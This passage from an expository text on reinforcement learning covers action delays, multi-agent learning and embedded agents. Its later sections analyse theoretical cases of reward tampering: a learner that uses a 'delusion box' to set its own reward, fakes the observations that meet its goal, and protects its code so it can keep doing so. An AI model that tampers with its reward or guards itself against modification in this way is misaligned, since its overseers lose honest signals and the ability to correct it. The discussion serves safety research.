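In the last row, the controller reads x as 10 and outputs −6.18 ten steps later. The motor applies that output for ten steps, which takes x to −51.8. The controller took its second reading just before the motor started, when x was still 10, so it outputs −6.18 again and x reaches −113.6. With this delay, the rule that was optimal without one drives the plant further and further from its target.

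### The previous action joins the state

The second row of the table shows the remedy for a delay of one step, which Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, worked out in general. In their turn-based version, the agent picks an action for the current state and the environment applies it to that same state:

$$\kappa(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

In their real-time version, the agent has exactly one step to choose, and both sides move at once:

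$$\kappa(s', a' \mid s, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a' \mid s, a)$$

Here a is the action the agent chose one step earlier. It carries the robot from s to s′ while the agent computes a′, which takes effect one step later. Because a command is already running, the robot's position alone no longer determines the probabilities of the next state, so the state has to become the pair (s, a). If x is 10 in the plant and the running command is −6.18, the next position will be 3.82, so the agent should choose −2.36. An agent that observes only x = 10 chooses −6.18 again and overshoots.

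Ramstedt and Pal prove that each kind of problem converts into the other.

- To turn a real-time problem into a turn-based one, the designer adds the previous action to the state and makes each new action wait one step. An ordinary agent taking turns with this enlarged environment produces exactly the same process as the real-time agent in the original one.
- To turn a game like chess into a real-time problem, the designer adds a binary variable that flips at every step. The board changes only on every second step, so the agent always has one step in which to think while nothing moves.

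The first conversion is mathematically the same as a constant delay of one step. If computation takes longer than a step, Ramstedt and Pal would split the policy into stages that each fit within one step. A longer delay leaves more commands pending. If there are three possible commands at each step and ten commands are pending, each position of the robot corresponds to 59,049 different states. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) addresses delays that vary, where the agent can't tell from a list of pending commands when each will take effect.

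Although the conversion is exact, it can make learning harder. Ramstedt and Pal tested Soft Actor-Critic, a leading algorithm for continuous control that, like the 1983 pole balancer, has one part that acts and another that evaluates. It performed worse in real-time versions of standard simulated robots than in the turn-based originals. It had to learn from data that its latest command would be part of the next state, a fact the designers already knew. Ramstedt and Pal built this fact into their own algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic, which learned much faster than Soft Actor-Critic in the real-time versions and earned higher returns.

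The new algorithm even beat a Soft Actor-Critic whose environment paused while it computed, in four of six environments, averaged over eight training runs each. It did so in simulated driving too, with four runs per task. Ramstedt and Pal suspect that the advantage comes from the new algorithm's ability to use a single network for acting and evaluating, so the results don't mean that acting in real time is easier.

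### Acting before learning

Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018), in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, shortened the delay without changing the state. They started with SARSA, a standard method of learning action values. A SARSA program observes, chooses its next action, updates its estimates and only then sends the command. Their reactive version sends the command before updating the estimates.

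In one experiment, a robot arm moved down towards an egg, and a person pressed a button to stop it. The program had learned to stop when it detected the press, and each learning update included an artificial delay of 50 milliseconds. Across four participants and 80 attempts with each version, standard SARSA broke more than four times as many eggs as the reactive version, which did about as well as a hard-wired stop. Reordering the steps doesn't remove the delay entirely. In a test without a human, the stop signal came at random moments, often during an update, and the reactive program's median reaction time was about half the added learning time.

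The method in *Thinking While Moving* lets a robot choose its next movement while the last one is still running. Its inputs include the previous action, the time taken to choose, and how much of the current movement remains. Synced's *Google Brain's DRL Helps Robots 'Think While Moving'* (2020) reports that the robot acted 31.3% faster in simulation than a version that stopped to choose each movement, and moved 49% faster in the real world. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AI enables robots to make decisions on the fly* (2020), the real robot's grasps succeeded about as often as before.

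A robot that chooses its next action while still moving can act faster but learn less well. In *PI-QT-Opt* (2022), models learned faster and ended up performing better on a set of moving tasks when the robot finished each action before choosing another.

VLASH, a recent method, applies the idea to large models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. As Live Science's *New AI technique helps robots complete tasks twice as fast* explains, VLASH uses the movements already scheduled to estimate where the robot will be, so it needs no separate prediction model. This works for the robot's own arm but not for an object such as a table tennis ball, which doesn't follow the robot's schedule.

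### Ten copies of a slow policy

In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) consider an environment that cannot be paused. They add a default behaviour to the MDP, such as staying still, for when no action is ready. They compare an agent with the best policy that could act at every step and separate the lost reward by cause. The agent loses some reward because it has to learn, as it would even if the environment paused. It loses the rest through inaction, when the default behaviour runs, and through delay, because its actions respond to old states.

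If the policy takes 200 milliseconds to choose an action and each step lasts 20 milliseconds, the robot follows its default behavior for nine steps out of ten. In the worst case, the loss from inaction continues at the same rate forever, however much the agent learns. As a remedy, Riemer and colleagues propose running ten copies of the policy and starting one every 20 milliseconds. A new action is then ready at every step, though each is based on a state ten steps old.

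The copies prevent the inaction but not the delay. In the worst case, the loss from delay at each decision is at least proportional to 1 − p¹⁰, where p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. This factor is about 0.10 if p is 0.99 and 0.65 if p is 0.9. It is zero in a deterministic world, where an agent could in principle calculate the state in which it will act.

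But a lower bound of zero doesn't guarantee that nothing is lost. If ten copies of the rule −0.618x controlled the plant, they would output eleven actions of −6.18 before the effect of the first reached any copy's input, and x would go from 10 to about −58. To prevent this, each copy would have to account for the actions the others were about to output. It can't read those actions because they don't exist yet when it starts computing.

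Riemer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Game Boy that ran at about 60 frames a second whether or not the agent was ready. In Tetris, single-process agents with a million parameters or more did no better than random play, while staggered copies kept much of their performance as the networks grew far larger. Results on Atari games depended on how predictable the game was, as the theory suggests. In Krull, agents beat human scores despite a long delay, but in Boxing the opponent was too erratic for a slow network to stay at human level. The number of copies needed grew in proportion to the computing time, and each copy had its own processor core.

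### Language models against the clock

The delay can be much longer for a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built games that keep running while the model reasons. They found that AgileThinker, which combines quick reactions with extended planning, did better than either one alone.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to make the trade-off itself. One of their games was Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road between moving cars. The cars advanced each time the model had generated a set number of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The table gives the percentage of games won on a task the models hadn't trained on, a round trip across the road.

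| Tokens before the cars move | Trained with the world paused | Forced to answer within the limit | Trained in real time, free to choose when to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 94.6 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 91.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 27.3 | 88.3 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 69.3 |

The model trained with the world paused lost only through what Schneider and colleagues call failures by inaction, in which a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning. The model with a forced limit lost only through bad moves.

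The third model did best under pressure. Unlike the others, it received new positions in the middle of its reasoning, and the cars sped up gradually during its training. In the game Snake, with 50 tokens per step, real-time training alone raised the average reward from 0.02 to 0.55, and adding these two changes raised it to 0.85. These results come from one model with four billion parameters in two simple games, with time measured in tokens instead of seconds.

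Slowness is only one of the difficulties. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on live and paused versions of computer tasks. Even with the world paused, Luna completed only 29.8% of the real-time tasks. Pausing also raised its success rate from 20.4% to 31.4% on tasks that required following changes over time but not acting quickly.

The other half of the assumption, that the agent waits for the environment, is built into the format of most language-model agents. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, point out that an agent that exchanges messages in a single stream can't act while reading, and they propose several parallel streams. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) instead keeps an unmodified model generating thoughts and interrupts it whenever a user speaks or a tool returns a result. The surrounding software keeps track of time, and the model only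 generates the next thought or message.

### Steps of any length

A defender of the standard interface can point out that it does not require steps of equal length. In a semi-Markov decision process, an action can last for any number of steps k, and the agent discounts whatever follows it by γᵏ. A navigator that chooses an exit and waits ten minutes for the result fits this model.

Continuous-time versions go further and do without steps. *Value Iteration in Continuous Actions, States and Time* (2021) defines the discount by a rate ρ per unit of time, so that a controller with steps of length Δt should use

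$$\gamma = e^{-\rho\,\Delta t}$$

If ρ is 0.5 per second, γ is 0.99 for 20-millisecond steps and 0.905 for 200-millisecond steps. With these values, the agent discounts a reward delayed by a given number of seconds equally at either step length.

Very short steps also cause a problem. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (2019) notes that deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to a change from acting 10 times a second to 50, even though acting more often should only help an agent. One reason is that an action matters less the shorter it lasts. If steering left for a tenth of a second is worth 1 point more than steering right, doing so for a thousandth of a second is worth about 0.01 more, and errors in the value estimates can easily hide the difference. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) replaces the standard updates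 because they fail when steps become infinitesimal.

*Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (2021) considers ordinary time steps short enough for most real robots, whose natural movements have frequencies below 5 cycles a second and whose controllers run more than 100 times a second. But a single copy of a policy that takes 200 milliseconds to compute each command produces only five commands a second.

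None of this accounts for the time the agent spends choosing an action. Travnik and colleagues, who include Sutton, object that neither MDPs nor semi-Markov processes capture a state that changes while the agent computes. A semi-Markov action can last ten minutes, but it still begins in the state the agent observed. A continuous-time policy typically responds to the state of the same instant, so choosing is still modeled as taking no time. The theory can include computation time by adding a delay, as Ramstedt and Pal do, but the length of that delay depends on the agent's computer.

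### Faster hardware, different environment

In the bare definition, the agent λ and the environment e are two separate functions. Suppose an engineer moves the 200-millisecond policy to a processor ten times as fast. λ doesn't change, because the policy still gives the same action probabilities after every history. But its commands now arrive one step late instead of ten, so the same actions have different consequences, and e has changed. Riemer and colleagues make this dependence on computing speed explicit by including the policy's computing time in their definition of the decision problem.

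The two versions of SARSA raise the same difficulty. Travnik and colleagues show that if the environment doesn't change while the agent computes, both versions choose the same actions and learn from the same experiences. Under the bare definition, they are therefore the same agent, even though one breaks four times as many eggs when the robot keeps moving during computation.

Under the control rule, the processor's speed belongs to the environment because the agent can't change it at will, just as it can't change the strength of its motors. But the processor also computes the agent's choices, so part of the machinery that makes the decision behaves as environment, adding a delay that the policy has to learn to handle.

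Treating deliberation as a kind of action would shorten the delay between observation and action but not remove it. The language model trained in real time decides after each token whether to continue reasoning, so a designer could define the agent as acting at every token, with "keep thinking" as one of its options. The time spent reasoning would then be a consequence of the agent's choices, and the agent could learn when reasoning is worth the risk. The delay would shrink from the time needed to generate a whole chain of reasoning to the time needed to generate a single token.

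The assumption of turns is therefore an approximation, and a good one when the world changes little during each computation. The 1983 pole balancer met this condition because its designers chose steps short enough that the pole couldn't fall beyond recovery between pushes. When the condition fails, replacing the agent also changes its environment. In Tetris, a larger network might choose better places for the pieces, but the pieces would fall further while it computed, so a lower score wouldn't show that it had chosen badly.

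## Two learners in one game: other agents as part of the environment

An engineer who installs a faster processor changes a robot's environment once, but another agent can keep changing it just by learning, as the pilot in the self-driving car changed the navigator's environment.

### Folding the partner in

The simplest way to handle other agents is to average over what they will do. Call the agent under study the focal agent. Let $a_1$ be its action, $a_{-1}$ the actions of everyone else and $\pi_{-1}$ the policy that produces them. In the full game, the next state and the reward depend on all the actions. The focal agent faces the averages:

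$$P'(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_{-1}} \pi_{-1}(a_{-1} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_{-1})$$

$$R'(s, a_1) = \sum_{a_{-1}} \pi_{-1}(a_{-1} \mid s)\, R(s, a_1, a_{-1})$$

The result is an ordinary MDP, the induced MDP, and the other agents no longer appear in it by name.

In a matching game, two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the partner plays A with probability 0.8, then A is worth 0.8 to the focal agent and B is worth 0.2, so the focal agent should always play A. But if the focal agent was still trying B often, the partner might learn from those rounds and start playing A with probability 0.3. A is then worth 0.3 and B 0.7. The rules of the game are the same, but the focal agent's environment has changed, and its old estimates favour the wrong action. An environment whose probabilities shift in this way is called non-stationary.

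The averaging loses nothing if the partner doesn't learn. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) proves that every policy of the focal agent produces the same runs with the same probabilities, and the same expected return, in the induced MDP as in the game. The proof requires the partner's policy to stay fixed during an episode and to depend only on the current state. If the partner remembers earlier rounds, the state has to include that memory, just as it had to include the robot's last action in the corridor.

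### Markov games

In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1994), Michael Littman made an early objection to the MDP view, calling it "solipsistic" because it makes every other agent part of the environment and therefore fixed in its behaviour. As an alternative, he took the Markov game from game theory. A Markov game has a set of states, and each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function. The next state depends on the actions of all the agents together. An MDP is a Markov game with one agent, and a game that fits in a payoff table is a Markov game with one state.

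Treating the opponent as a second agent rather than as part of the environment changes what counts as a good policy. Every MDP has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each induces an MDP in which the best policy is to play paper every time. An opponent who learns will soon respond by playing scissors every time. The safe policy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, but the agent has no reason to randomise in any induced MDP.

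Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, estimates a value for each combination of the agent's action a and the opponent's action o, and chooses the mixture of actions with the best worst case:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s, a, o)$$

Littman tested it against ordinary Q-learning in a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. After a million steps of training, he froze each policy and trained a new Q-learner, the challenger, to beat it. The table gives the percentage of games that each policy won.

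| Learner and training opponent | Against random play | Against a hand-written policy | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against a second minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against a second Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

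Two Q-learners trained against each other, each treating the other as part of the environment, produced the best result against the hand-written policy. Littman put this down to luck, since one of them had happened on a defence that suited that opponent. The learned policy never won a game against its challenger, an opponent trained to beat it, because any deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. Minimax-Q should have broken even with its challengers but fell slightly short, apparently because a million training steps weren't enough. Minimax-Q also assumes the opponent will make the most damaging move, which makes sense only when one side's gain is the other's loss.

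### Hunters, penalties and a climb

Partners who share a goal have no reason to exploit each other, so a learner should be safer ignoring a partner than an opponent. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) studied hunters that chase randomly moving prey on a grid. Independent hunters, which each ran Q-learning and learned nothing from each other, easily beat hunters that moved at random. When one hunter could make the catch alone, sharing policies or records of successful hunts sped up learning but didn't improve final performance. Sharing what they saw helped hunters that could see far enough, but it interfered with training when their sight was short.

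The result was different when it took two hunters to catch the prey. Tan found that hunters who could locate their partners started more slowly but reached a level of performance that independent hunters never did. They started slowly because a hunter that tracks its partners has to learn about every combination of their positions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of hunters.

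Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, reduced the problem to games with a single state and a shared reward. An independent learner estimates a value for each of its own actions. A joint-action learner observes its partner's actions too, counts how often the partner has played each one, and estimates a value for every pair of actions. In the penalty game, one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell. Some cells contain k, which is zero or negative.

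| Penalty game | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 0 | k |
| Middle | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | k | 0 | 10 |

Early in training, the partner plays more or less at random, so with k = −100 the top and bottom rows average −30 and the middle row averages 0.67. Both players move to the centre and earn 2, and neither gains by switching while the other stays there. The top and bottom rows have the higher average only if k is above −8, and Claus and Boutilier found that the chance of reaching 10 rises as the penalty shrinks.

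| Climbing game | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Middle | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In the climbing game, bottom and right look best against a random partner, with averages of 3.67 and 1.67, and every other action has a negative average. The players therefore begin with that pair, which yields 5. Once the row player settles on bottom, the column player discovers that centre yields 6. The row player then discovers that middle yields 7, and the learners stop there. If the row player alone moves to top, the payoff is −30, and the row player would prefer top only if the column player chose left at least 47% of the time. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a more recent kind of independent learner stopped earlier, at 5. The game is still used as a test, and *QSIM* (2026) reports that many algorithms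 still settle for the safer outcomes.

The joint-action learners coordinated slightly faster in a simple matching game but otherwise behaved much like the independent learners, even though they had learned that top and left together give a reward of 11. A joint-action learner rates each of its own actions by averaging over its partner's past behaviour, which gives roughly the value that an independent learner estimates directly. Claus and Boutilier prove that both kinds eventually reach an equilibrium, a pair of actions that neither player can improve on alone, provided that exploration fades suitably, but they don't prove which equilibrium the learners will reach.

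Knowledge of the partner helped only when the learners also explored differently. One exploration rule rates each action by the most it could earn if the partner matched it, weighted by how likely a match seems. In the penalty game with k = −10, learners using this rule reached a payoff of 10 every time. Without the weighting, they did badly because the top and bottom actions look equally good and the two players have no basis for choosing the same one.

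### Where ignoring the others works

The difficulty these games isolate doesn't always arise in larger problems. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues trained teams for combat scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and estimated only its own value function. With little tuning, these teams did as well as or better than those trained with the leading methods of the time, which estimated a joint value for the whole team. The researchers suggest that PPO may be robust to some kinds of non-stationarity. This would fit PPO's design, because the algorithm discourages large policy changes in a single update, and an agent's environment changes slowly if its teammates do.

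Later results have not settled which approach is better. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) note that independent learners are not guaranteed to find the best policy, and that earlier work had found them good in some domains and bad in others. In *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) returned to predators and prey on a grid, with limits on speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage, and independent learners often beat it, even though the agents could observe everything and the tables were small enough for exact values.

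Treating the other agent as part of the environment often works in practice, even when the assumption that the other agent's policy is fixed is false. It seems to work worst when a good outcome requires both agents to change together.

### Steering a partner that learns

An agent can also do worse than necessary by overlooking that its partner learns from its behaviour. Suppose two players earn 10 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and both have played B for 50 rounds. The partner assumes the agent will choose A as often as it has so far, and picks the best reply. The partner will therefore switch to A once the agent has chosen A in more than one sixth of all rounds.

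Treating the partner's current policy as part of the environment makes A worth 0 and B worth 2, so the focal agent stays with B. But if it plays A for 11 rounds and earns nothing, the partner switches. The agent gives up 22 points over those rounds, then makes them up in three more by earning 8 extra points per round. Claus and Boutilier discuss such deliberate sacrifices and observe that planning them in full can be intractable.

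Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built such foresight into a learning rule called LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its parameters θ₁ to raise its return against the partner's present parameters θ₂. A LOLA learner raises its return against the parameters that the partner will have after its next update, and takes into account that its own policy affects that update. This adds a second term to the direction of learning:

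$$\nabla_1 V_1 + \eta\, (\nabla_2 V_1)^{\top}\, \nabla_1 \nabla_2 V_2$$

$V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two returns, ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the derivatives with respect to each player's parameters, and η is the size of the partner's learning step.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of the second term. Each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Defecting therefore scores 1 more in the current round, whatever the other player does. Suppose the focal agent defects after each defection by its partner and cooperates with probability c after each cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.96, cooperating lowers the partner's score by 1 now and raises its expected discounted score in the next round by 1.92c. If c is above about 0.52, the partner's own learning moves it towards cooperation.

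An ordinary learner has no reason to raise c, because against a fixed partner each extra act of cooperation lowers its score by one point. LOLA's second term is the product of the focal agent's gain when the partner cooperates more and the effect of c on the partner's learning. Both factors are positive, so the term pushes c up.

Foerster and colleagues ran this game 50 times with each kind of learner. The LOLA pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, and averaged −1.06 per round. The ordinary pairs learned to defect and averaged −1.98. In a separate comparison, a LOLA learner paired with an ordinary one earned −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so each did better than learners in an ordinary pair.

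In the main version of these experiments, each learner could read the other's parameters exactly, which helped it a good deal. In a harder game, where two players collected coins of either player's colour, about 80% of the coins that LOLA learners picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the partner's parameters from its behaviour.

LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use it. *COLA* (2022) calls this arrogant behaviour, since each player expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. A learner can instead assume that its partner uses LOLA, but that assumption is wrong if the partner does the same. An idealised agent facing an exact copy of itself can't solve this by reasoning one level higher. In Foerster and colleagues' test, when a learner went one level higher against a LOLA learner,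 both did slightly worse. *LOQA* (2024) describes several later fixes, including one that combines LOLA with a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees.

### How long a lesson lasts

If an agent's partners keep learning, it matters how long what the agent has learned will stay useful. Malenfant studies patterns that recur in successful runs, such as finding a key, reaching a door and opening it. A pattern's coverage is the share of successful runs that contain it.

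Suppose each of the partner's updates changes its action probabilities, in any state, by at most cη, where η is its learning rate and c is now a constant. An episode with T steps gives that change T chances to take effect, so the probability of any set of runs shifts by at most Tcη per update. Coverage counts only successful runs. If a fraction $p_0$ of runs succeeded at the start, the loss of coverage can be larger than the shift by a factor of 1/$p_0$. A pattern whose coverage starts at a margin m above the required level is therefore safe for at least

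$$E = \left\lfloor \frac{m\, p_0}{c\,\eta\, T} \right\rfloor$$

episodes. For example, let the pattern appear in 95% of successes when the agent needs 75%, let half of all runs succeed, and let an episode last ten steps. If the partner's probabilities move by at most 0.001 per episode, the guarantee covers 10 episodes. A partner that learns a tenth as fast extends it to 100.

This is a lower bound, and a partner that has stopped learning may preserve the pattern forever. To prove that the lifetime is proportional to 1/η, Malenfant must also assume that the partner keeps moving in a direction that erodes the pattern. This holds, for example, in a game where the partner can keep the usual route open or divert traffic, and earns more by diverting. A pattern's coverage also doesn't guarantee that the agent can still carry it out. Every successful run might still pass through the door while the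 partner becomes less willing to hold it open.

In a two-player corridor simple enough to solve exactly, the lifetime grew almost perfectly in line with 1/η. The evidence from learned partners in a richer task is weaker. In a foraging game with eight pairings, falling coverage predicted failures with an old partner better than falling returns did, scoring 0.971 against 0.743 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. But Malenfant chose that measure after the planned one had scored only 0.526, and evaluated it on the same pairings. Two larger studies with designs fixed in advance supported coverage as a warning signal, but one used a control task and the other a digit-recognition task, so neither tested what happens when a partner learns.

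Malenfant describes a learning partner as moving the boundary between agent and world. But under the control rule, the boundary stays where it was, because the focal agent controls exactly what it controlled before. Only the behaviour of things outside the boundary changes.

### A partner and a weighted coin

In the matching game, a partner who plays A with probability 0.8 is the same environment to the focal agent as a coin weighted to show A 80% of the time. If the probability falls to 0.3, the partner may have learned, or someone may have swapped the coin.

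Under the bare definition, an environment that contains a learning partner can still be stationary. The environment e is a function of the whole history, and a partner with a fixed learning rule responds to that history in a fixed way. The partner who needed 11 rounds of A was predictable from a count of past moves, so if the state includes that count, the sacrifice is ordinary planning in an MDP. The environment seems to drift only when the state leaves out what the partner has learned. The interface can therefore describe other agents correctly. Its weakness is that it doesn't identify which parts of e are agents.

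This definition also makes agency depend on whose problem someone is solving. In the climbing game, the row player is the agent and the column player is part of the environment, but swapping their roles gives an equally correct description. A designer could also have one controller choose both players' actions. It would try all nine joint actions and settle on the one that yields 11, avoiding the obstacle that stops two separate learners. The payoff table is the same in all three descriptions, so we can't tell from it whether the game contains one agent or two.

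A Markov game represents each player separately, so we can use it to ask questions about equilibrium and exploitation that we can't express in an MDP. But the modeller has to list the players, with their actions and rewards, before applying the theory. Someone who suspected that a source of As and Bs was an agent could test this by rewarding it for mismatches, since a learner would change its play and a coin wouldn't. The focal agent can't run that test through its own interface, because its actions don't set the partner's reward.

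## A program inside its own environment: embedded agents

In the climbing game, either player can ruin the other's payoff, but neither can change the other's memory or the rule it uses to choose actions. A program on a real computer is an embedded agent, meaning that its code and memory are physical parts of the world it acts on, and that world's dynamics run it. Events in that world can therefore change both its memory and its rule.

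### AIXI

AIXI is an ideal agent that isn't embedded. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines it in one line. The interaction runs in cycles up to a fixed lifetime m, and in cycle k the agent chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

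- Each q is a program that might be the environment. A universal computer U runs q on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has received so far, along with the future under consideration.
- The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves a program's weight and simpler worlds count for more.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
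- The alternating sums and maximums average over what the environment might return and then pick the best action at each later cycle, given what the agent will know by then.

Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Action A earns a reward of 1 in both worlds, while B earns 0 in the more likely world and 4 in the other. With one cycle left, AIXI chooses A, because B earns 0.8 on average. With two cycles left, it tries B first. If B earns 4, AIXI repeats it for a total of 8. Otherwise, it switches to A for a total of 1. The average is 2.4, compared with 2 for choosing A twice, so AIXI explores without a separate rule for exploration.

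*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI as the result of taking Bellman's equations and replacing the unknown environment with a weighted mixture of computable ones. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent can beat AIXI on a measure of intelligence that averages reward over all computable environments with these weights. But no program can carry out the full calculation, so a computer can only approach AIXI's choices in the limit.

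The calculation also isn't part of any world that AIXI considers. Each program q receives finished actions as input and has no access to whatever produced them. Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, with a reward that depends partly on its battery. If the robot fell down the stairs and crushed its processor, AIXI would, under the formula, still choose an action in every cycle up to m. AIXI can consider a world in which a fall makes all later rewards zero and all later actions useless, but not one in which the fall changes how it chooses.

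### Code and memory that the world can change

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the separation between agent and environment in stages. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) let the environment read the agent's code. This alone means that no agent can be best in every environment, because, as *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out, for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all other agents 1. Such an environment doesn't fit the bare definition, because it could give different rewards to two programs with the same action probabilities.

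An agent that can also rewrite itself can permanently stop being an agent. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an offer of a very high reward to an agent if it makes itself able only to repeat a default action from then on. A reward maximiser should accept if the offer is genuine. But suppose accepting is worth 100 if the offer is genuine and 0 if it isn't, while refusing is worth 40. The agent then accepts whenever it thinks the offer is more than 40% likely to be genuine, and if it is wrong, it can't recover.

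*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. For example, the can-collecting robot might be able to replace its reward with a constant 100 at every step. It would make the change if it judged the future by the new reward, but if it used its current one, it would refuse because it would see that its later self would collect no cans. If it failed to foresee that its later self would behave differently, it might make the change by accident.

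Foreseeing those consequences is difficult for an agent that requires certainty. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that change themselves only if they can find a proof supporting the change. A system that can prove too much about itself quickly becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while a more limited system may be unable to approve obviously good ones.

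The world can alter the agent's memory too. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring observe that AIXI keeps a perfect record of its history, whereas a real agent's memory is part of its environment. They show that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. Suppose a driver must go straight at one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look the same and something erases the driver's memory in between. A driver with a fixed rule does the same thing at both junctions and never arrives, while one who tosses a coin at each arrives a quarter of the time. This problem can't occur under the bare definition, because λ always receives the whole history.

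### The delusion box

An agent can also interfere with its own inputs. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent sends the box a program that can replace any observation with another. Ring and Orseau compare four agents built like AIXI but with different aims, and then make the agent's code part of the world, so that the world can rewrite it.

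| Agent | What it maximises | With a delusion box | With a box and rewritable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward | Sets its own reward to 1 | Protects its code so that it can keep using the box |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal, judged from its observations | Fakes the observations that meet the goal | May find a safe place to use the box, or may pursue the real goal |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its inputs | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Comes to resemble an agent that only tries to survive |
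| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out possible environments | Doesn't use it consistently | Keeps learning, but more cautiously |

The reinforcement learner doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r̄ be the average reward without it. Trying the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), since rewards can't exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

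$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that normally earns 0.5 per step switches by the time P reaches two thirds, and one that normally earns 0.9 switches by the time P reaches about 0.91.

Hutter thinks AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, which he calls taking drugs, because an early death would lower its long-term reward. Ring and Orseau note that their reinforcement learner, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and receive information about the world. In their simplest case, where its code can be rewritten and it fully knows its environment, the learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. They argue this for a special case and expect it to hold more widely.

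The delusion box does not change the formal interface. The box is part of e, and λ still maps histories to actions, so AIXI could discover the box like anything else in its environment. But the textbook places reward outside the agent because the agent must not be able to set it at will, and the box lets the agent do that.

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function itself from tampering with the information that function uses. The can-collecting robot would do the first if it edited its program to count each can as a hundred, and the second if it held a photograph of cans in front of its camera. Having the robot judge plans by its current reward function discourages the edit but not the photograph, because the current function would count the photographed cans.

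To address the photograph problem, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the agent calculate utility from its model of the world rather than from its observations. A robot that understands photographs would then gain nothing by holding one up. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that this requires an accurate model, but replies that agents with bad models have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Hibbard's later paper, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes a related defence for agents that learn to model their own calculations of value.

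### A world that contains an equal

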